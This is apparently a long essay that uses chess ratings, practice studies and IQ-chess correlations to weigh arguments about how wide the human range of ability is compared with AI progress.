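The zero point of the rating scale is arbitrary. ChessBenchLLM, a benchmark for language models, gives its random mover 400 because that is the lowest rating on the website Lichess, and it allows negative ratings for weaker players. Shifting the zero moves all the ratings on a scale together, so the choice would be harmless if every figure in the table came from the same scale, but they come from different ones. On Murphy's ladder, where the random mover had 477, Stockfish came out at only about 2,700. The distance from random moves to a superhuman engine was about 2,200 points there, hardly more than the human range alone is supposed to cover. Combining the 477 from that ladder with the 3500 from Regan's work therefore mixes two units.

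The same thing happens at the top of the scale. *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022), a study of professional players, compares Stockfish 14's CCRL rating of 3544 with Carlsen's FIDE rating of 2856. The 688-point difference is not a true measurement, because the engine's rating comes from games between engines and Carlsen's from games between people.

Engine lists don't agree with one another either. Computer Chess Index rates Stockfish 18 at 3553, 3627 or 3665, depending on the time limit. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, rates it at 3829 on one list and 4093 on another, both for games that start with the back-row pieces shuffled. These ratings span 540 points, though not all of them are for ordinary chess. The Swedish association's *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2022-12* (2022) rated an earlier version, Stockfish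 15, at 3574. Pohl (2026), who runs his own engine tests, fixes Stockfish 19 at 3905. He calls his unit "Celo", for computer Elo, because he thinks engines have no human or realistic Elo numbers now that they are superhuman.

Testers also affect the rating gaps between engines by choosing the starting positions. A contributor to the thread on random play explains that CCRL games usually start from positions in which White is already about a pawn better, because strong engines draw too many games from the normal starting position. Each pair of engines plays both sides. More lopsided openings lead to fewer draws, which allows larger rating gaps. Two engines that would draw nearly every normal game can therefore have clearly different ratings.

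Even within one pool, a gap of 2,000 points depends on the assumption that odds multiply at each step. The same thread describes a game that breaks this rule, in which each player draws a number from their own bell curve and the higher number wins. Matched to Elo's formula at a gap of 400 points, this game also nearly agrees with it at 200 points, with expected scores of 0.75 and 0.76. At 2,082 points, Elo's formula gives odds of 160,000 to 1, and the bell-curve game more than 500 billion to 1. Ordinary tournament results can hardly distinguish the two, since players so far apart seldom meet. So a ladder with a few big steps can produce a different total from one with many small steps, and every estimate for a random mover depends on some ladder.

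Another contributor asks about an engine that flips a coin before each game, then plays like Stockfish on heads and plays the worst moves it can find on tails. It would score about 50% against both a beginner rated 800 and Carlsen, rated 2882, so its rating should be both 800 and 2882. Elo's system works well for people because nobody plays like this. Someone who beats strong players almost always beats weak ones too, but this isn't guaranteed to hold for every possible program.

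Comparing people with other species takes a task that both can learn, because a chess player that moves at random can't stand in for a mouse or a chimpanzee. In a 2023 discussion on the forum LessWrong, someone mentioned a 1960s experiment with the oddity problem, in which the subject has to pick the odd object out of a group. Monkeys needed 1,470 trials to learn it, chimpanzees 1,310, children aged four to six 760, and the best human group 138.

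The best group needed 622 fewer trials than the children, who needed 710 fewer than the monkeys, so by subtraction the gap between the two human groups is slightly smaller than the gap between the children and the monkeys. By division it is much larger, because the best group learned more than five times as fast as the children, who learned about twice as fast as the monkeys. The slowest humans here are small children, so the experiment doesn't show how far apart adults are. But it measures learning, which chess ratings don't, and the answer still depends on whether we subtract or divide.

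### Alexander's two explanations

On Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander asks whether the worst human chess players, such as someone who gets checkmated on the second move, might play almost as badly as possible. This fits his suggestion that brains have to emulate a chess player, much as Minecraft blocks can be arranged to emulate a calculator. He cites chess masters who say they just "see" patterns on the board, and children who multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads, as signs that some people can use more of their brain's power than others.

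The ratings support the first part of this only loosely. A beginner rated 800 is only 7% to 30% of the way up the scale, but under the rating model, that beginner's odds against a random mover are between about 6 to 1 and 750 to 1. Someone who has learned the rules and looks for captures already plays better than random. If brains are unsuited to chess, the wide human range is also less relevant to the narrow-range claim, since people might differ mostly in how well they run the emulation. Chess would then be a poor guide to abilities that brains evolved for, though the human range seemed wide in driving too.

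In his other explanation, the wide range is real and extends to intelligence in general. He imagines a "Zoological IQ" on which mice score 10, chimpanzees 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. The village idiot is far above a chimpanzee, yet three quarters of the distance from zero to Einstein lies within the human range. A project that took five years to reach the chimpanzee's level and kept progressing at the same rate could need about another fifty to pass Einstein.

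Alexander made up the numbers, and his evidence for them is thin. He cites the encephalization quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with what its body size would suggest: 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The chimpanzee figure is five times the mouse figure, while the human figure is only three times the chimpanzee figure. By subtraction, though, the human lead is larger (5 against 2), and Alexander admits that he doesn't know which comparison to use. He also cites a sample of 46 men whose brains ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, and says that this difference is about the same as the one between the smallest of them and a chimpanzee. But his own range for chimpanzees is 275 to 500, which makes that gap 550 to 775, larger than the 450 between the men. He thinks that brain size understates human variation, because most harmful mutations would make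 a brain less efficient without making it smaller.

Alexander thinks a wide human range would be good news in one way, because machines would take a long time to cross it in common sense or political judgement, as they did in chess. The bad news is that evolution would have got from something like a chimpanzee to Einstein very quickly, which suggests that general intelligence is easy to scale up once it exists. He compares it to the hydrogen bomb, which was hard to invent but easy to make bigger. Machines could therefore cross even a wide human range quickly, though he concedes that chess engines haven't improved this way.

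### The champion and the median

The person who started the 2023 LessWrong discussion rejected Yudkowsky's drawing and claimed that, in chess, the best humans seem to be closer to optimal play than to the median human. They also claimed that the gap between Carlsen and the median human is 10 to 1,000 times the gap between the median human and a "dumb human".

The ratings give the first claim reasonable support. If the median human plays at 800, Carlsen's peak is 2,082 points above the median, so he is closer to perfect play than to the median as long as perfect play is below about 4960. If the median is 1500, the level of an ordinary club player, that limit falls to about 4260. Regan's range of 3500 to 4000 for perfect play is below both limits. Most people have never studied chess, though, so the median reflects how many people play more than what a typical person could learn to do.

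The second claim depends on the unit. In rating points, with the median at 800, a factor of 10 would put the "dumb human" about 208 points lower, and a factor of 1,000 would put them two points lower. A factor of 10 is possible if neither person really plays chess, but a factor of 1,000 would almost have to be a coincidence. Measured in odds, the two gaps that differ by a factor of 10 in rating points are 160,000 to 1 and about 3 to 1, which differ by a factor of about 48,000. Chess evidence doesn't show which unit is the right one for comparing distances in ability.

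The person who opened the discussion had said that the median human can't invent general relativity or solve the most famous open problems in mathematics. One person replied that these tasks are by definition at the very top of human ability, so the median person would fail at them however narrow the human range was. This objection doesn't apply to chess, because people of every level play the same game.

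### Yudkowsky's story about a chess club

Yudkowsky's 2025 story *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* uses chess ratings. Mr. Humman, a middling player, believes that he belongs to the "top tier" of chess, where players have different strengths but nobody is really better than anybody else. He puts his chances against Mr. Assi, a visiting International Master, at 40%. Another character, Tessa, calculates that since International Masters are rated 2400 or more, a 40% chance would make Humman about 2330, which he plainly isn't. Assi beats him while editing an essay and playing two other people. Humman blames luck and suggests that they form a team, so that each can cover the other's weaknesses.

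He also objects that no single number can summarise a chess player. Tessa answers that Elo needs only a regularity in results, not a number inside anyone's head: if one player usually beats a second, who usually beats a third, then the first will probably beat the third. To explain this, she pictures every possible position with an arrow pointing to whichever of two players would probably find the better move. When 90% of the arrows point to the same player, that player wins most games.

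When the story turns to artificial superintelligence, Humman denies that anything could be smarter than a human, because he thinks humans have reached the top tier of intelligence. Tessa replies that he isn't even as smart as the mathematician John von Neumann, and that the gap between von Neumann and a superintelligence could be much wider.

This seems to conflict with Yudkowsky's old drawing, since the story depends on large differences between people. He can hold both views, because a difference can decide nearly every game and still be small compared with the distance from the best people to the top of the scale. But chess isn't an example of that, because by the estimates in the table, the distance from the champion to perfect play is either smaller than the human range or roughly equal to it. Humman is wrong about himself, and wrong that people have reached the ceiling, but chess does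 have one, and the best engines may be close to it. Whether general intelligence has a comparable ceiling is a separate question, and Tessa argues for plenty of room above humans on other grounds, such as the limits that birth and a 20-watt energy budget place on the brain.

One reader objected that Tessa's defence of Elo assumes some moves are simply better than others, when a move might be good against cautious players and bad against aggressive ones, as in rock-paper-scissors. The same reader cited *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, a 2020 paper in which Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind suggest that skill in a game runs vertically and that each level of skill has a ring of styles that beat one another in a cycle. The rings get thinner towards perfect play. Another reader answered that style matters little between two people picked at random, because their difference in skill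 is usually too large.

A third reader described two bots that never make a theoretical mistake. Bot A plays like a strong engine that sets problems for humans, and it beats every human. Bot B offers a draw whenever the position is theoretically drawn and resigns whenever it is lost. If chess is a draw, Bot B would draw almost every game, and its rating would settle near its opponents' ratings. On a website full of beginners, it might never get past 1000. So perfect play has no single rating, even in principle, and estimates such as 3571 apply to a player that is perfect and also tries to win.

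### One line for people and machines

Humman's last defence is that intelligence isn't a single scale, and much more careful people make similar arguments. In the 2023 discussion, one participant argued that a single number works for humans because they cover a limited range and their abilities tend to correlate, and that neither condition holds for other kinds of minds. Critics of present AI systems add that a program can match experts at one task and be useless at another that looks easier, so "ten times worse than a human" is meaningless. Defenders of a single scale reply that this unevenness will matter less if machines go from worse than people at almost everything to better at almost everything within a few years.

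Tessa objects that Humman's argument proves too much, because it would also show that he is no smarter than a squirrel. This is a good reply to anyone who says that minds can't be ranked at all, but it doesn't show how far apart they are, and the narrow-range claim is about the size of the gaps. One can be sure that von Neumann is smarter than Humman, and Humman smarter than a squirrel, without having any idea whether the gap between the two men is a tenth of the gap between Humman and the squirrel or ten times as large.

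## Practised players: hours of study and the gap between beginner and champion

Carlsen may be better than a beginner mostly because he has practised for more hours. Matthew Barnett, who writes about the future of AI, makes this argument in *Two explanations for variation in human abilities* (2019), a reply to Katja Grace's case for a wide human range. He thinks the dispute rests partly on confusing skill with learning capacity, and that Grace's evidence from chess and other games concerns only skill.

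### Barnett's reply

Barnett argues that people mostly learn in the same way. They take in lectures and read at roughly the same speed, and those who speed up a video or try speed-reading remember less. Almost nobody finds a way to become an expert that beats years of focused practice. He gives the example of a student who takes a graduate mathematics course without the prerequisites and can't follow even the basics. He says that student lacks preparation but may be about as good at learning as everyone else in the room.

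Barnett's main example is Carlsen, who he is sure would beat him even upside-down and blindfolded. But Carlsen has played for several hours a day since he was five and Barnett has hardly played at all, so the result would mostly reflect their difference in practice. The fairer comparison, he says, is between Carlsen and experts who have practised as much. He expects plenty of variation there too, but "not nearly as much" as between Carlsen and himself.

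He gives two testable versions of the idea. *Equal rates* is the claim that people with the same background knowledge and motivation learn new tasks at roughly the same speed. *Open to all* is the claim that most people could learn whatever the best have learned, if they tried. A mouse couldn't learn chess however hard it tried, and no human could learn chess in 90 dimensions, but on this view most people could learn to play ordinary chess very well.

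Either version can be true without the other. If slow learners need eight times as long as fast ones but still reach the top, everyone can get there, though at very unequal rates. If everybody improves at the same speed for a thousand hours and then each person gets stuck at a different level, the rates are equal but most people can't reach the top.

Barnett quotes a remark by Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, that favours *open to all*. Four hundred years ago, about 15% of people in western Europe could read, and Khan suspects that a clergyman of the time would have guessed that a great school system might raise this to 20 or 30%. He thinks people now similarly underestimate how many could learn calculus. One reader replied that under a strict definition of literacy, 20 or 30% may be about right even today. Barnett says his main argument doesn't depend on Khan's optimism, though *open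 to all* seems to rely on it heavily.

Barnett also concedes that some people can't learn calculus however hard they try, and he has a second explanation for them. If somebody broke a different part in each of a hundred identical machines, some would stop, some would slow down and some would carry on as before, although all of them would still have nearly the same design. On this *damaged-parts explanation*, which Grace had also suggested, similar brains perform very differently because each has different harmful mutations or other faults. Barnett counts even a wandering mind and his own habit of procrastinating on Reddit as faults. He expects that people with no faults would learn almost equally well, but he adds that there aren't really any such people.

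The damaged-parts explanation keeps the premise that human brains share a design, but it gives up the conclusion that people learn about equally well. Chess results could hardly refute this explanation, because anyone can attribute a difference that remains after equal practice to damage. One reader objected that people who struggle to read or add up count as humans too, so if they learn much less easily than others, humans have a wide range of learning ability. That seems right, since damage might explain why the range is wide but wouldn't make it narrower.

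More than a year later, after some readers had given his two earlier versions fairly low probabilities, Barnett proposed a weaker claim. He said that, given equal background and motivation, people differ much less in how fast they learn new tasks than in how well they perform tasks they have learned, though learning rates are still "highly unequal". One commenter guessed the reverse, that expert plumbers all do similarly good work but bright plumbers become experts faster than dull ones. Barnett answered that plumbing may have a low ceiling, and that in chess or Go the brightest players will end up much better than the dullest. Another commenter said that learning rates differ a lot and depend heavily on general cognitive ability.

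### Drexler and Chollet on learning and skill

Barnett credits the distinction between learning and competence to the engineer Eric Drexler. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, Drexler observes that people call a child intelligent for what they can learn and an expert intelligent for what they can do. An expert who took a drug that blocked new long-term memories could still solve hard problems, and people would still call that intelligence.

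In people, skill and the ability to learn usually go together, since people learn from their work as they do it. AI developers routinely separate the two by training a system with a learning algorithm, then releasing a fixed version that need not learn anything more. They can also copy a system's skill to another machine by downloading it, whereas a chess master has to pass on his skill by teaching.

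The AI researcher François Chollet draws a similar distinction in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over some range of tasks, taking into account its prior knowledge, its experience and how hard it is to generalise to those tasks. If two systems start with similar knowledge and have similar experience, the more intelligent one ends up with more skill. Chollet calls skill "merely the output of the process of intelligence", and a system can be very skilled but have little intelligence if its builders supply unlimited experience or built-in knowledge.

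*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a question-and-answer commentary, accepts the point for chess and Go, where training data and prior knowledge can inflate performance. It also raises the doubt that efficiency at acquiring skills covers everything people mean by intelligence. Drexler's expert gives some reason for that doubt. If competence is also a form of intelligence, Yudkowsky's line is ambiguous, because Einstein's place on it might reflect what he was able to learn or what he had learned.

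### Hours to master level

Anders Ericsson, a Swedish psychologist, made the strongest case that practice explains expertise. In his best-known research, from 1993, he and two colleagues asked violinists to estimate how much they had practised in each year of their musical lives (described in Macnamara et al., 2014, *Deliberate Practice and Performance in Music, Games, Sports, Education, and Professions*). By age 20, the best had practised for more than 10,000 hours on average, the good ones for about 7,800 and the least accomplished for about 4,600.

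Ericsson called the activity that mattered *deliberate practice*. It is structured work designed to improve performance, usually tiring, rarely enjoyable and impossible to keep up for more than a few hours a day. He argued that a lifetime of it could explain the difference between experts and normal adults without talent being scarce. He allowed for inherited differences in motivation and activity level, but not in cognitive ability. If he was right, Barnett's *equal rates* should hold fairly well among motivated people.

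In 1973 Herbert Simon and William Chase estimated that a chess master had spent 10,000 to 50,000 hours on the game, and that a player rated between 1800 and 2000 had spent 1,000 to 5,000.

Gobet and Campitelli (2007), in *The Role of Domain-Specific Practice, Handedness and Starting Age in Chess*, tested these ideas on 104 Argentinian players with national ratings from 1490 to 2473. The players reported how many hours per week they had spent on chess in each year of their lives, alone and with other people. The researchers used archived rating lists to find when each player first reached 2200, the master level.

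The 34 players with the necessary data took an average of 11,053 hours to become masters, near the bottom of Simon and Chase's range. The fastest needed 3,016 hours and the slowest 23,608, about eight times as many. For solitary study only, the range was 728 to 16,120 hours, a 22-fold difference. Some players had spent more than 25,000 hours on chess without becoming masters.

The eightfold ratio compares the two extreme cases among 34 players recalling decades of chess, and errors of memory tend to collect at the extremes. The standard deviation, 5,538 hours, is safer to use. A master one standard deviation slower than average needed about three times as long as one who was equally far ahead. However, the sample also understates the spread, because it omits players who would have needed 40,000 hours and never became masters. Gobet and Campitelli think measurement errors are very unlikely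 to explain the whole eightfold difference.

Some of the variation might come from how people practised. *Not All Practice Is Created Equal* (2026) followed 44,213 players on Chess.com, using time-stamped records of their activity rather than their memories of it. The players spent more than 90% of their time playing games, but activities resembling deliberate practice were 3.61 times as efficient for learning. Two players with the same number of hours could therefore have had quite different amounts of useful practice, and Barnett's fair comparison would have to match players on type of practice as well as hours.

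But the type of practice probably can't explain the whole eightfold ratio between the slowest and fastest Argentinian masters. Even if the fastest had only studied and the slowest had only played games, a factor of 3.61 would account for less than half of it. Players on Chess.com also chose how to train, so some of the advantage of studying may come from the sort of person who chooses to study. *Equal rates* looks false for chess, at least for any ordinary meaning of "roughly equal".

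Barnett's weaker claim does better, depending on the unit. Gobet and Campitelli fitted this equation to their players' national ratings:

rating = 946 + 243 × log₁₀(hours of practice with others) + 168 (if the player had ever had a coach)

Ten times as much practice with other people goes with 243 more rating points. The slowest master needed about nine times as many of these hours as the fastest, which at that rate corresponds to only about 230 points, while the whole sample spanned 983 points. So, measured in rating points, the players differed much less in learning speed than in skill. Measured in hours, the masters resemble the commenter's plumbers, since they all reached the same rating but some took eight times as long as others.

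The equation also casts some doubt on *open to all*. On this line, a coached player would need about 19 million hours to reach Carlsen's 2882, and an eighty-year life has only about 700,000. Errors in people's memories make such lines too flat, but even if the true slope were twice as steep, the player would need about 290,000 hours, or fifty years at sixteen hours a day. These estimates lie too far outside the data to be taken literally, but they do suggest that the average player's progress wouldn't lead to Carlsen's level, however long it continued.

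Gaschler and colleagues followed the tournament results of 1,383 players for ten years and found that exponential learning curves fitted their progress better than power functions, according to the research review *Psychological perspectives on expertise*. A player on an exponential curve levels off by closing the same fraction of the remaining distance to a ceiling each year, whereas gains on a power curve keep shrinking but need not approach a ceiling. If each player has a separate ceiling, practice alone won't take most people to the top, though a player could also level off because a job or a family leaves less time for chess.

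The average hours in Gobet and Campitelli's sample give a rough idea of how much of the human span practice could cover:

| Group | Average national rating | Average hours so far |
|---|---|---|
| No title, no international rating | 1780 | 8,303 |
| No title, international rating | 2030 | 11,715 |
| FIDE master (the title below international master) | 2165 | 19,618 |
| International master | 2300 | 27,929 |

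The three grandmasters didn't answer the questions about practice. A club player at 1780 is 980 points above a beginner at 800, nearly half the way to Carlsen's peak. The international masters are 1,500 points above the beginner, or 72% of the way. National ratings in Argentina ran a little below international ones, by up to 90 points for the four strongest players, so these shares may be slightly too low. But they probably overstate what practice would do for a person picked at random, because people who spend 28,000 hours on chess are unlikely to be typical learners.

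### What equal practice would leave

Psychologists usually report the importance of practice as a share of *variance*, the square of the standard deviation. David Hambrick and colleagues reanalysed six earlier studies of more than 1,000 chess players and found that deliberate practice accounted for 34% of the variance in skill, after correcting for measurement error. According to Research Live's *10,000 hours to genius theory questioned*, grandmasters in one study had practised for between 832 and 24,284 hours, and 13% of the intermediate players had practised more than the average grandmaster. In *Accounting for expert performance*, Hambrick's group defended the finding against Ericsson and repeated that most of the reliable variance was still unexplained.

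Macnamara et al. collected 88 studies with 11,135 participants and found that deliberate practice explained 26% of the variance in performance in games, 21% in music, 18% in sports, 4% in education and less than 1% in professions. The figure for games comes from only 1,291 people, not all of whom played chess.

Ericsson and his colleague Kyle Harwell kept only those of the same studies that met their criteria for purposeful or deliberate practice. According to *Given that the detailed original criteria for deliberate practice have not changed*, a reply to Macnamara and Hambrick, this raised the figure to more than 50% after correction. The figure therefore depends a good deal on what counts as practice, and critics doubt that Ericsson applied his definition consistently. According to *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*, he rejected Neil Charness's chess studies because they didn't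 record whether a teacher had supervised the practice, but cited them in support of deliberate practice in a chapter published the same year.

The highest figure for chess comes from those studies, and several of Ericsson's critics produced it. In *The Impact of Domain-Specific Experience on Chess Skill*, Burgoyne, Nye and colleagues (2019) reanalysed Charness's data on 377 players. Hours of serious study, hours of tournament play, the number of chess books owned, lessons and the age at which the player became serious together explained 63% of the variance in peak ratings. Lessons didn't make an hour of study more effective, although Ericsson and Charness had expected them to.

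A share of variance sounds larger than the same change in rating points. If practice explains 34% of the variance, the standard deviation among equally practised players is the square root of the remaining 66%, or 81% of what it was. The peak ratings in Charness's data had a standard deviation of 267 points, and two players picked at random from a normal distribution differ on average by about 1.13 standard deviations. That gives the following gaps:

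| Share of variance that practice explains | Standard deviation at equal practice | Average gap between two players |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 267 | 301 |
| 26% | 230 | 259 |
| 34% | 217 | 245 |
| 50% | 189 | 213 |
| 63% | 162 | 182 |

Even with the highest estimate, matching players for practice removes only about two fifths of the average gap between them. Two players who had practised equally would still be about 180 points apart on average, and many pairs would be much further apart. This is poor support for *equal rates*.

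It doesn't refute Barnett's point about Carlsen, though, because all the players in these studies were serious about chess. In Charness's data their ratings ran from 1150 to 2650, with an average peak of 2087. People like Barnett, who hardly play, weren't in the sample. If researchers added a thousand of them, the share of variance that practice explains would rise sharply, since hardly anybody gets to 1800 without playing a lot of chess. So the published percentages probably understate how much practice matters across the whole span from 800 to 2882.

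Barnett's fair comparison has a similar problem. He proposes comparing Carlsen with other *experts* who have put in the same time, which leaves out everyone who put in the time and didn't become an expert. *Checkmate to deliberate practice* (Gobet and Ereku, 2014) comes close to this comparison. In June 2014 Carlsen was rated 2881, and the next ten players averaged about 2781. He had learned the rules 18 years earlier, while the other ten had been playing for 24.6 years on average. He told an interviewer that he hardly played before he turned eight, so Barnett's "ever since he was 5" overstates his practice by about three years. He became a grandmaster at 13, five years after he started to take chess seriously.

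Gobet and Ereku conclude that practice alone can't explain Carlsen's lead, but they count years of practice, and nobody has published his hours. The first person on any list will also tend to look remarkable beside the next ten, whatever the reason for his lead. A gap of 100 points between these players is weak evidence of how much equally practised players differ in general, because these are the most successful people who ever practised that hard.

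The Argentinian players who spent more than 25,000 hours without becoming masters make a better comparison, since nobody selected them for success. Carlsen would have reached about 25,000 hours by age 23 if he had spent 32 hours a week on chess from age eight. His peak was at least 680 points above theirs, about a third of the distance between him and a beginner. But these players probably began later and had less help, so their circumstances may still explain some of the gap.

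### Starting age and the Polgár sisters

Starting age seems to matter even apart from hours of study. In Gobet and Campitelli's sample, 24% of those who began playing seriously by the age of 12 became international masters or grandmasters, compared with one in 55 of those who began later. The relative difference was much smaller at a lower level: 76% of early starters and 55% of late starters reached a rating of 2000. Players who started earlier had higher ratings even after controlling for total hours (a partial correlation of −0.40 between starting age and rating). Burgoyne and colleagues found a smaller effect in the same direction, but in 1996 Charness's group found none after accounting for hours of study.

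Gobet and Campitelli suggest that children notice concrete patterns more readily than adults do, and that young brains may be more plastic. Their results fit this idea, because speed-chess ratings depended somewhat more on starting age than ratings for slower games did, and players with only five minutes for a whole game must rely more on recognising patterns. Parents and clubs may also notice gifted children early and encourage them, in which case an early start would partly be a sign of talent.

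Starting age is part of what Barnett calls background, so *equal rates* would have to apply to people who began at the same age. A 30-year-old beginner will almost certainly never become a grandmaster, so *open to all* would have to be a claim about what that person could have done with an early start.

László Polgár, a Hungarian educator, believed that upbringing makes geniuses and tried to show it with his own children. He and his wife taught their three daughters at home, with chess as the main subject. Judit began intensive practice at four and became a grandmaster at 15 years and 4 months, the youngest ever at the time. Susan also became a grandmaster, and Sofia became an international master. All three reached international level, compared with a quarter of the early starters in Buenos Aires. One family would be very unlikely to produce three such players by luck, so the training must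 have helped a great deal.

We can't tell from the experiment how most children would have done, because the sisters shared parents as well as a training plan, and there was no comparison group. One reader of Barnett's post argued that if education were enough, any billionaire could produce a hundred Einsteins from healthy children. Another thought Polgár had underestimated the effect of IQ, but expected the scheme to work with children whose IQ was above 130.

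The sisters also reached different levels. Their peak FIDE ratings were 2735 for Judit, 2577 for Susan and 2505 for Sofia. The 230-point gap between Judit and Sofia corresponds to odds of nearly 4 to 1 under the Elo model. Their training wasn't identical, since the younger girls could learn from their older sister, and they may not have been equally keen. Still, practice planned by their family from early childhood produced three very strong players who were clearly not equal, and none of them reached the level of Kasparov or Carlsen.

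Children who learn quickly also do not always go furthest. Gullich, Barth and colleagues (2025) reviewed research on more than 34,000 top adult performers, including Nobel laureates, Olympic champions and the world's best chess players. According to Scientific American's report on the review, *Here's how much practice you need to become the best*, the most promising children rarely reached the top as adults. This is less surprising than it sounds, because very few people of any kind reach the top. But it is a reason not to treat learning capacity as a single speed, since the person who learns fastest in the first thousand hours may not be ahead after ten thousand.

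### When talent leads to practice

All these studies have the same weakness. People decide for themselves how much to practise, and those who are good at chess have more reason to carry on. Suppose two children join a club on the same day. One learns quickly, wins most of her games and plays ten hours a week for ten years, a total of 5,200 hours. The other learns slowly, loses, plays three hours a week and gives up after two years, with 312 hours. The difference in how fast they learned came first and caused much of the difference in practice. But a psychologist who interviewed both would find that the stronger player had practised much more, and might conclude that practice explained her greater skill.

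Robert Sternberg, a psychologist who studies intelligence, raised this objection to Ericsson in 1996. He wrote that practice may correlate with success because it is a "proxy for ability", as people stop doing what they don't do well. Gobet and Campitelli make the same point about chess players, who are rewarded for practising when they win. Some of the 34% or 63% that practice seems to explain may therefore be due to talent.

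Dropping out also affects who gets studied. Researchers usually recruit at clubs and tournaments, so they would miss the second child in the example, who gave up. Surveys of practised players therefore probably show a narrower range of learning ability than there is in the whole population. The players with 25,000 hours and no title are valuable because they kept playing after they stopped improving.

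Random errors in players' memories of their hours have the opposite effect, making practice look less important than it is. Researchers can partly correct for these errors, but neither that correction nor the Chess.com records solve the problem that players choose how much to practise. Solving it by experiment would mean assigning thousands of hours of chess to some children and none to others, whether or not they liked the game. Psychologists can at least test players' intelligence and count their hours in the same study, which separates some of the effect of talent from that of practice.

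The confound weakens Barnett's example but doesn't invalidate it. Carlsen studied chess for many hours, but Gobet and Ereku mention that at five he also knew the area, population, flag and capital of every country. An unusual memory for facts may have helped him benefit from chess study sooner than other children. Barnett's lack of study may only reflect a lack of interest in chess, and we can't tell from that how fast he would have learned.

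### Machines that don't learn

The data support a modest version of Barnett's reply. Perhaps half or more of the 2,082 points between a beginner and Carlsen separates people with thousands of hours of practice from people with hardly any, but several hundred points remain between people who have practised equally. Only those several hundred points count against *narrow learning capacity*, and some of them may come from differences in starting age, teaching and type of practice. The data don't support *equal rates*, which would mean that none of the span is evidence of a wide range in learning capacity.

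Either way, the reply does not support the claim about a *narrow building gap* for the programs that climbed from 800 to Deep Blue's level. Hitech, for example, owed its gains to its programmers and had no learning capacity that they could put to work for 11,000 hours. The programmers of such a program have to supply all its skill, so they have to cover the whole distance from beginner to champion even if the two are equally good learners and differ only in how much they have studied.

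Barnett thinks progress in AI is mostly about what computers can learn and how fast. He notes that AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, needed about a hundred million games to reach Lee's level, while Lee had played about 50,000. That is a factor of 2,000, compared with eight between the fastest and slowest masters in Buenos Aires. This suggests that people are close together as learners compared with a machine of that period, although AlphaGo was learning Go and the Argentinians were learning chess. The comparison is weaker evidence of how long a machine takes to learn, since a computer can play millions of games in the time a person needs for a few. Barnett wasn't sure what his distinction implied for the speed of AI progress, and called the implications "non-obvious".

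## Tested players: intelligence scores and chess ratings

Players who have practised equally still end up hundreds of rating points apart, and general cognitive ability is the obvious possible explanation. A reader who commented on Grace's *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’* (2015) framed the question in terms of neural networks, which engineers train first on something very general and then on one task. Like Barnett, the reader thought the best chess players might have had much more of the specific training, and asked how much performance changes when the general training varies and the specific training stays fixed.

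Nobody can run that experiment on people. But psychologists have been giving intelligence tests to chess players since the 1920s, and a few have also counted the games the players had played or the hours they had spent on chess.

### An average of 0.24

Anders Ericsson, who thought that practice explained expertise, wrote with two co-authors in 2007 that IQ and expert performance are uncorrelated in chess, music, sports and medicine. A correlation measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation. Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues (2016) checked the claim for chess in *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill*, a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. They searched 2,287 articles and found 19 studies that measured both cognitive ability and chess skill, with 1,779 people in 26 separate samples.

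| Ability | What a typical test asks for | Average correlation with chess skill |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning | Completing an unfamiliar pattern | 0.24 |
| Comprehension-knowledge | Vocabulary and general information | 0.22 |
| Short-term memory | Repeating a string of digits | 0.25 |
| Processing speed | Quick, simple comparisons | 0.24 |

The four correlations average 0.24, with a 95% confidence interval (the range that probably contains the true value) from 0.19 to 0.28. The link is weak, with test scores accounting for about 6% of the variance in chess skill (the square of 0.24). If test scores and chess skill both follow bell curves and we pick two players at random, the one with the higher test score will be the better player about 58% of the time.

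Full IQ tests gave a lower average correlation, 0.10, with an interval so wide (−0.19 to 0.38) that the figure is nearly useless. The average came from only six results, one of which was a correlation of −0.51 in a group of 23 strong young players in England. Without that group, the average for full IQ rises to 0.24, the same as for the separate abilities.

Chess skill correlated at 0.35 with scores on numerical tests, 0.19 with verbal tests and only 0.13 with visual-spatial tests. The low visual-spatial correlation is surprising because chess looks like a spatial game. In a summary from the University of Graz, the psychologist Roland Grabner suggests that players with high numerical intelligence are best at calculating moves, and that general visual-spatial thinking hardly matters.

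Grabner and two colleagues also produced the best-known positive result for adults. They tested 90 Austrian tournament players rated from 1311 to 2387 and found a correlation of 0.35 between full IQ and rating. Experience was the strongest predictor of playing strength, and experience, current tournament activity, intelligence and personality together accounted for about 55% of its variance.

Most other studies of adults found no link between intelligence and chess skill. In 1927 Djakow, Petrowski and Rudik compared eight grandmasters with people who didn't play and found no difference in general intelligence. In *Planning abilities and chess* (2006), Unterrainer's group compared 25 players with 25 non-players. The players did better at the Tower of London, a puzzle that requires planning several steps ahead, but no better at fluid reasoning. Among the players, test scores had almost no relation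 to ratings.

These null results are weaker evidence than they look. In a sample of 25, a correlation has to reach about 0.40 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation is 0.24, about four out of five studies of that size will fail to detect it. Grabner's group had also found no significant link in a study of 47 adults. But by 2014 Grabner had concluded, in a review described in Pacific Standard's *Expert Chess Players Are Smart. Yes, That Was Questioned*, that expert players have above-average intelligence and that their strength is related to it.

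### Samples that are already bright and strong

The average of 0.24 also combines kinds of player with very different correlations. The correlation for fluid reasoning was 0.32 in samples of young people and 0.11 in samples of adults. It was 0.32 among unranked players, who have no official rating, and 0.14 among ranked ones. In samples with an average rating of 2000 or more it was −0.10, though the interval runs from −0.34 to 0.14.

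Ericsson had predicted something like this. He thought that strong players acquire methods specific to chess that let them get around the limits of their general abilities, so intelligence matters for beginners but gradually stops mattering as they become experts. If he was right, a brighter child will learn the game faster, but a less bright one who keeps playing can catch up.

Burgoyne and colleagues are cautious about this reading because age, rank and the measure of skill all varied together. All the adult samples consisted of ranked players, and most of the young players were unranked. The studies measured ranked players' skill by their rating, and almost always measured unranked players' skill with a test of chess problems. Among ranked players only, the correlation was 0.27 for the young and 0.11 for adults, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

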